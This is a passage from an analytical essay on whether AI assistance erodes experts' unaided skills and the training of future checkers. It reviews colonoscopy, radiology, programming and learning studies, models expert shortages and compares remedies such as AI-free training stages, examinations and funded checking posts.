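In a study by Pedersen and colleagues, thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it entirely. The researchers measured the percentage of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

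| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five points, so the trial is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one but does not rule out a smaller one. It also had no separate comparison group. The experienced doctors may never have come to depend on AI, since it had not improved their detection.

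Both results can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline that affected only very small polyps. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, also worked on the Norwegian one.

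The American veterans' study is far larger, with more than 334,000 colonoscopies, and it did have a comparison group. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without them. But the increase was measured while doctors had AI available. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the researchers had no record of whether the software was on during each procedure.

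The study is therefore good evidence that making AI available helps, but it is almost no evidence about what doctors can do without it. If their unaided rate had fallen from 51% to 45% and the AI had added ten points, the facilities would have reported 55%. An editorial published with the study warns that the devices could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone removes them (described in Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Dominitz and colleagues themselves write that deskilling "remains undetermined".

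### Evidence from other professions and the missing trial

There is even less evidence outside colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports none for people who carry out ultrasound scans. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents assessed 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built into the system. Comparing these conditions can show how AI affects a reading, but finding out how months of use affect an experienced radiologist requires a later test without AI.

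Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected significantly less when they expected AI support. This is evidence of reduced effort, which can appear within a single session. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* reports a survey of lung specialists' opinions on the risk, but such opinions can mislead, as the game players' high ratings of their own unaided success show.

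Experiments with other people give more reason for concern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved fewer problems than a control group after losing access to AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of a task closer to a checker's work, judging whether claims were true. Over several weeks, participants became less accurate on new claims they judged immediately after using AI. Neither result shows what would happen to someone with 27 years of practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that a large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way.

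Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of whether prolonged AI use reduces experienced professionals' unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for a crossover trial, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. Researchers would test every doctor without AI before the trial and after each period. They would also need a gap between the periods, because the effects of using AI might last into a later period without it.

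A hospital network could learn nearly as much by introducing AI at different sites on randomly chosen dates and testing unaided skill at all of them. The veterans' network had such a schedule, but it has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will have no unexposed group. Networks that haven't yet introduced AI can still test their doctors' unaided skill first.

### Whether practice without AI helps

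The usual proposal is that doctors regularly work with the software off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this, along with separate records of how doctors perform with and without AI. They also suggest simulation as an alternative to real patients. The idea is sensible, but none of these studies compared doctors who had such sessions with doctors who didn't.

The existing studies don't offer much support for scheduled practice without AI either. The Polish doctors performed almost half of their later procedures without AI, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule as practice, and their detection fell in those procedures. If AI caused the fall, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix of aided and unaided work and did not decline, but nobody can tell whether the unaided work protected them. Practice may do more for skills that people would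 otherwise stop using completely.

People usually look to aviation as a model. Airline pilots fly by hand some of the time and take regular simulator tests in which equipment fails. Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills, but this does not show how much hand flying is enough to keep those skills. Flying by hand also depends more on physical coordination than reading a scan or checking a statistical analysis does. Simulator tests may be more useful for a hospital to copy than regular hand flying, because they show how someone performs in a rare emergency without waiting for one.

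Radiologists can practice on each case by interpreting the scan before seeing the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on lung nodules, argues that this preserves their skills. In the studies it combined, this approach added about 78 seconds per case, although the increase could be due to chance. The argument is reasonable, since the radiologist does the whole task every time, but whether the approach prevents deskilling remains untested. It is also hard to use in a live colonoscopy, because the doctor would have to inspect the bowel twice.

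Periodic testing can reveal a loss of skill early enough for retraining, though it doesn't preserve the skill by itself. One doctor's ordinary results usually aren't sensitive enough to show a loss. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and another 820 from after it. The 19 Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. A set of recorded examinations with known polyps would work better, because every recording can contain something to find and all the doctors can see the same ones. However, it wouldn't test how well they steer the camera.

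### Which lost skills matter

Experts have always given up some skills when a tool made them unnecessary. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation", and suggest that an endoscopist who puts less effort into scanning each frame could put more into exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the growths. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, working poorly or misleading.

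The chance that AI will be unavailable is, by itself, a fairly weak reason to preserve a skill. Suppose AI raises detection by 4.9 points, the difference between the two groups in the veterans' study, but on days when it breaks down, doctors detect six points less than they did before using it. If it breaks down on 2% of days, detection still rises by about 4.7 points on average. A hospital with a reliable system and a spare device could reasonably accept the loss on those days.

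Experts still need to be able to check the AI's results, because the AI can be wrong at any time. A pathologist who stops counting cells by hand may become slow at it, but this matters little as long as she can still tell when the software has counted the wrong cells. If she can no longer tell the cells apart, she can't check the count. Likewise, a statistician can forget how to do a regression by hand, but he still needs to recognise that the missing blood tests in the hospital's report make its result meaningless.

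In colonoscopy, the doctor needs to recognise normal tissue to dismiss a false alarm. To notice what the AI has missed, she also has to keep searching, a habit the software may weaken. The software can mark only what the camera shows, and in the veterans' study it did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, polyps that can become cancerous and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors who wait for the software's marks will miss the lesions it doesn't capture. The Polish study left sessile serrated lesions out of its detection rate, so it can't show whether doctors became worse at finding them.

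None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether doctors got worse at checking the AI while it was on, for example by rejecting fewer false alarms or noticing fewer unmarked polyps. A hospital could measure this by repeating its seeded-error test each year, with errors of equal difficulty, and giving the same test to colleagues who have not yet started using the system.

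## Training new experts, and what happens if fewer are trained

Never learning a skill ("never-skilling") is a more serious problem than losing one ("deskilling") for anyone who will need people to check AI results in 20 years, because those who trained with AI always on may have no earlier skill to recover. There may also be fewer people able to check, because employers that give junior work to AI may hire fewer juniors.

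### How people learn to check

People mostly learn to check work by doing the work themselves, making mistakes and having someone correct them. A junior analyst who spends a year merging hospital records will probably count a missing blood test as a zero at some point. Once a colleague points out the mistake, she will look for it in other people's work and in an AI system's. But AI can now do much of this routine work, and few managers will pay a beginner to spend a week on a task an AI system finishes in ten minutes.

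In an essay published by Boston University, an author trained in medicine and biostatistics describes using AI during an internship to build software that extracts statistics from published papers. The author reviewed the code by hand and found that the AI had applied established methods incorrectly. The author had never trained in software engineering, and colleagues knew little about it either, so they checked the engineering by spot-checking the output rather than the code. The author had earlier spent years assembling datasets for more than 30 cardiology studies, and says this required time more than judgment. Doing that work may still have built the judgment the author used to catch the statistical mistakes, though this is only one person's account.

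*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* describes how a trainee surgeon traditionally examines a patient with a complex fracture and proposes a plan, which a senior surgeon then challenges. If an AI system supplies the plan, the trainee may get good at checking plans without learning to make them. I doubt such a trainee would be good at checking them either, because reviewers who don't work out their own answer have little to compare the AI's with.

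Some people learn to judge work they can't do themselves, as Collins did with gravitational-wave physics, but they still need to learn from people who do it.

Cottingham (2026) describes three ways in which medical students could become "never-skilled", meaning that they never acquire the skills in the first place. AI may supply the answers, so they never develop clinical reasoning. They may not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it. Or they may stop monitoring their own reasoning and not notice when they are unsure. All three are plausible, but Monnerat, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, cautions that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking. The best experiments so far have studied people other than clinical trainees.

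### Learning with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once. None had used Trio, but all except four had at least four years of coding experience. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write full solutions to both tasks. The others had the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and Trio's main concepts.

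Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to a checker's job because they require explaining why code is wrong.

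The typical programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical programmer without it. Some of these errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. This fits the idea that people learn from their mistakes, although the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from AI use.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they used the assistant.

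| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

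People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But these groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The study also lasted only about an hour, and participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as they could. A programmer who needed Trio for her job might go back and learn it properly.

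The three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* were larger and simpler. Online volunteers worked through fraction problems or reading questions. Some of them had an assistant based on GPT-5, which already had the answers to the fraction problems. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

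| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers chose participants using a test given before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six points. The difference in skipping in that experiment could be due to chance.

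In that second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The groups probably differed in ability or motivation from the start, so this comparison doesn't show that hints are harmless. People who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people who never had it, and ignoring the assistant is unlikely to have caused that difference.

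The participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the final test immediately afterward. Some may have been annoyed at losing the assistant, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. For a future checker, skipping problems may matter more than getting them wrong, because difficult cases take persistence. The researchers suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take.

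### Training that uses AI well

AI can also help teach trainees, and several studies report that they perform better when they use it. As with experts, though, only a later test without AI can show what they have learned.

*Upskilling or deskilling?*, the study of radiology residents mentioned earlier, had no such test. The residents scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.67 without AI, 0.79 when they could request it and 0.81 when it was always on, and their errors fell. Savardi and colleagues call this upskilling, but the residents had an accurate program to consult. They did resist some of the program's larger errors, which is a useful skill.

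In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned dental students to an hour's training on X-rays of tooth decay, with or without an AI program's coloured marks. The next day, the 79 students who completed the study read new X-rays without AI. The group trained with AI averaged 27.7 out of 60, and the other group averaged 27.4.

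The study found that training with AI did not impair unaided reading. However, neither group scored higher after the training than before it, so there was little learning for AI to help or harm. The AI group finished the final test about three minutes faster than the other group, but it had been nearly three minutes faster before the training too.

Other results are mixed. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, describes a study in which medical students who trained with AI got better at identifying hip fractures, especially those who started with low scores. In another study, students who trained with AI on chest X-rays did no better than a control group. Students in the hip study practised on 100 cases, while those in the chest study practised on only 15 and used a less accurate AI.

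In a trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 residents learned to read breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with software scored 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. If the software group took the final test without the software, the result is promising for hospitals that are short of teachers, though 12 people is very few. *Learning from the machine* reached the opposite conclusion about chest X-rays and describes AI assistance in its title as "not an effective learning tool". In that study, eight residents read 150 X-rays, then four read another 200 with AI and four read the same 200 without it.

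The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists did no worse after losing AI than before they had it. This is also evidence against the idea that any use of AI harms a trainee's skills, although these endoscopists were not complete beginners.

Practice without AI takes a long time. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 inexperienced readers studied 3,000 cases on their own, and their accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. With an AI program, it then rose immediately to 75.8%. A trainee or a busy department would be drawn to the faster improvement, even though the trainee keeps only the gain from practice when the program is off.

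### How many people are entering

In August 2026, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22–25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI is destroying jobs in general, and the title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement".

The gap may have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, and an American tax change that year made software development more expensive for many firms. These changes came around the time ChatGPT appeared, and young programmers were especially exposed to them. An earlier 2025 version of the study still found a gap after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. That makes interest rates a weaker explanation, but firms may still have cut junior programmers first for reasons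 unrelated to AI.

The finding also provides little direct evidence about scientists and doctors, since many of the exposed jobs are in areas such as software and customer service. It is most relevant to fields where people learn to check results by working in a junior job, as programmers do, and less relevant where they learn in a formal training programme.

Some American universities have cut doctoral places, mainly because of money. *The Harvard Crimson* reported in October 2025 that Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences would cut doctoral places in science by more than 75% for two years, amid a higher tax on its endowment and uncertainty about federal funding. The US National Science Foundation offered 1,000 graduate fellowships in April 2025, about half as many as the year before, and added 500 in June.

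AI could make such cuts larger or longer-lasting. A professor who loses a grant may give an AI agent the analysis she would have given a new student, and may not go back to hiring students when the money returns. Admissions figures can't show this, because they don't record why a laboratory took fewer students. A better test would compare laboratories that had steady funding but adopted AI at different times. It should also count postdoctoral researchers and technicians, whom doctoral admissions leave out.

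In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years. American programmes instead offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported a jump in interventional radiology positions in March 2026. Interventional radiologists carry out procedures guided by scans, so that increase is weaker evidence about people who mainly read images. Public funding also limits the number of places, so these figures don't simply reflect what hospitals expect of AI.

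### Why a shortage appears late

If entry to a profession did fall, nobody would notice a shortage of experts for years. Imagine a field with 1,000 experts in which 4% leave each year and training takes ten years. It stays the same size if 40 people start training each year and all of them finish. Now entry halves to 20. For ten years, the people who qualify are those who started before the cut. After that, the number of experts in year t is

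500 + 500 × 0.96^(t − 10)

The field shrinks towards 500, the size at which 20 new experts a year replace the 4% who leave. The last column of the table shows what happens if people notice the decline in year 15 and immediately restore entry to 40 a year.

| Year | Experts if entry stays at 20 | Experts if entry returns to 40 in year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
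| 15 | 910 | 910 |
| 20 | 830 | 830 |
| 25 | 770 | 770 |
| 30 | 720 | 810 |
| 40 | 650 | 880 |

In this example, the field acts when it has lost only 9% of its experts, but the number of experts keeps falling for another ten years because the new trainees have not yet qualified. Fifteen years after they start to qualify, the field is still 12% short.

Training 60 people a year from year 15 would bring the field back to 1,000 experts by about year 35. But by year 25 it would have 600 trainees and only 770 experts to teach them, or nearly eight trainees for every ten experts, compared with four originally.

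The first ten years may look like an improvement, because the number of trainees falls from 400 to 200 and experts spend less time teaching and more time checking. The number of qualified experts will look normal for a decade, so anyone who wants an early warning should count the people who start training.

Never-skilling could cause the same loss without reducing the number of certified experts. If 40 people a year still qualify but half never learn to work without AI, the field will still have 1,000 certified experts, but the number who can check a result independently will fall as shown in the middle column of the table. Only a test of their skills would reveal the loss.

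Real fields have faster options, such as recruiting from abroad or from neighbouring fields and persuading people to retire later. If, from year 10 onwards, 3% of experts left each year instead of 4%, about 910 would remain in year 20 instead of 830, although people can't postpone retirement indefinitely.

#### If AI reduces the need for checkers

A field can manage with fewer experts if there is less checking to do. If AI cuts the expert time each result needs by 28%, and the number of results stays the same, 720 experts can do the work of 1,000. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had 44% less reading to do with AI, so savings of this size are realistic for some tasks.

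The number of results will probably grow, though. If it grows by 3% a year, it will be about 80% higher after 20 years, and the 830 experts who remain could keep up only if the time needed to check each result had fallen by 54%. Given how quickly AI systems already produce hypotheses and proofs, 3% may be a low estimate. On the other hand, proof assistants have removed most of the human time from one kind of checking.

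Nobody can forecast well how many experts a field will need in ten years. Training too many wastes money and is hard on people who spend ten years preparing for a job that no longer exists. But trained people can often move to related work, and a programme can cut its intake the following year. A field that trains too few has to wait ten years for more. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if programmes had followed Hinton's advice and closed in 2016, the gap would have begun around 2021, when hospitals still needed people to read scans. I think the risk of a shortage justifies training somewhat more people than the best forecast calls for, but not keeping every programme at its present size whatever AI can do.

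### Comparing the remedies

*AI In Dental Education* holds training programmes responsible for never-skilling because they let students advance whose performance depends on AI. None of the proposed remedies has been tested in a trial with future experts, but they differ in what they could achieve.

#### Training stages without AI

Heidari and Mohseni want new researchers to choose and carry out methods, interpret results and correct mistakes without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests similar limits for young doctors. The learning experiments give some indirect support for such limits, which would also preserve the routine work that people learn from.

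It is difficult to enforce a rule that trainees work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to a platform that let them record screens. Such a rule is easier to enforce in an operating theatre, where a hospital can supervise trainees, than on doctoral students working at home, where their university can't see what they do.

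Patients can still benefit from AI while trainees learn to work without it. A trainee can record her reading of a scan before seeing the AI's, and a supervisor can then review the differences before anyone acts on either. Trainees also need a later stage of training with AI, because people who have never seen an AI system fail won't know what its mistakes look like.

#### Oral and practical examinations

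Heidari and Mohseni would rather test what students can do than police how they work. They propose that students defend their methods aloud, carry out an analysis live and criticise work they have not seen before. Criticising unfamiliar work is the closest of these to a checker's job. For that test, examiners could include deliberate errors and results that are surprising but correct, as a hospital would to test its reviewers.

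Examining candidates takes very little expert time. If two experts spend half a day on each of 40 candidates a year, the whole field spends 40 working days. An examination at the end of training finds the problem ten years too late, so students should take one early and then every year or two. Programmes that introduce AI for some trainees before others could use the same examination to find out whether AI affects what they learn.

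#### Credit for mentoring

Senior researchers may now get more done with AI than with a student, who takes years to train. Heidari and Mohseni therefore want universities to reward mentoring in hiring and promotion. They would judge mentors by their trainees' independent work, later jobs and letters rather than by co-written papers, which are easy to produce in large numbers with AI. They would also allow research grants to pay for time spent mentoring.

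This addresses a real disincentive, but slowly, and it risks rewarding professors who attract the strongest students instead of those who teach best. Some mentors will also need training, because trainees often know the technology better than their supervisors do, as *Deskilling dilemma* points out.

#### Paid checking posts

Examinations and rules about AI can't help if nobody enters the field. Heidari and Mohseni ask funders to pay for work that explains, replicates and teaches results found by AI. They also consider replicating published work by hand to be good training. Funders could combine the two by creating junior posts for checking AI-suggested results. Of the four remedies, only this one directly adds people, and it would also reduce the backlog of unchecked results.

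Junior checkers' posts would have to involve more than approving AI outputs. A junior checker would learn more if she repeated analyses from the raw data before seeing the AI's conclusion, and if a senior colleague planted errors for her to find and went through the ones she missed.

In the example above, replacing the lost entrants takes 20 additional training posts a year, or 200 at any one time once the ten-year programme is full. These posts are expensive, and the shortage they are meant to prevent won't appear for ten years. Funders may be more willing to pay if trainees spend their training checking results that people already want to use.
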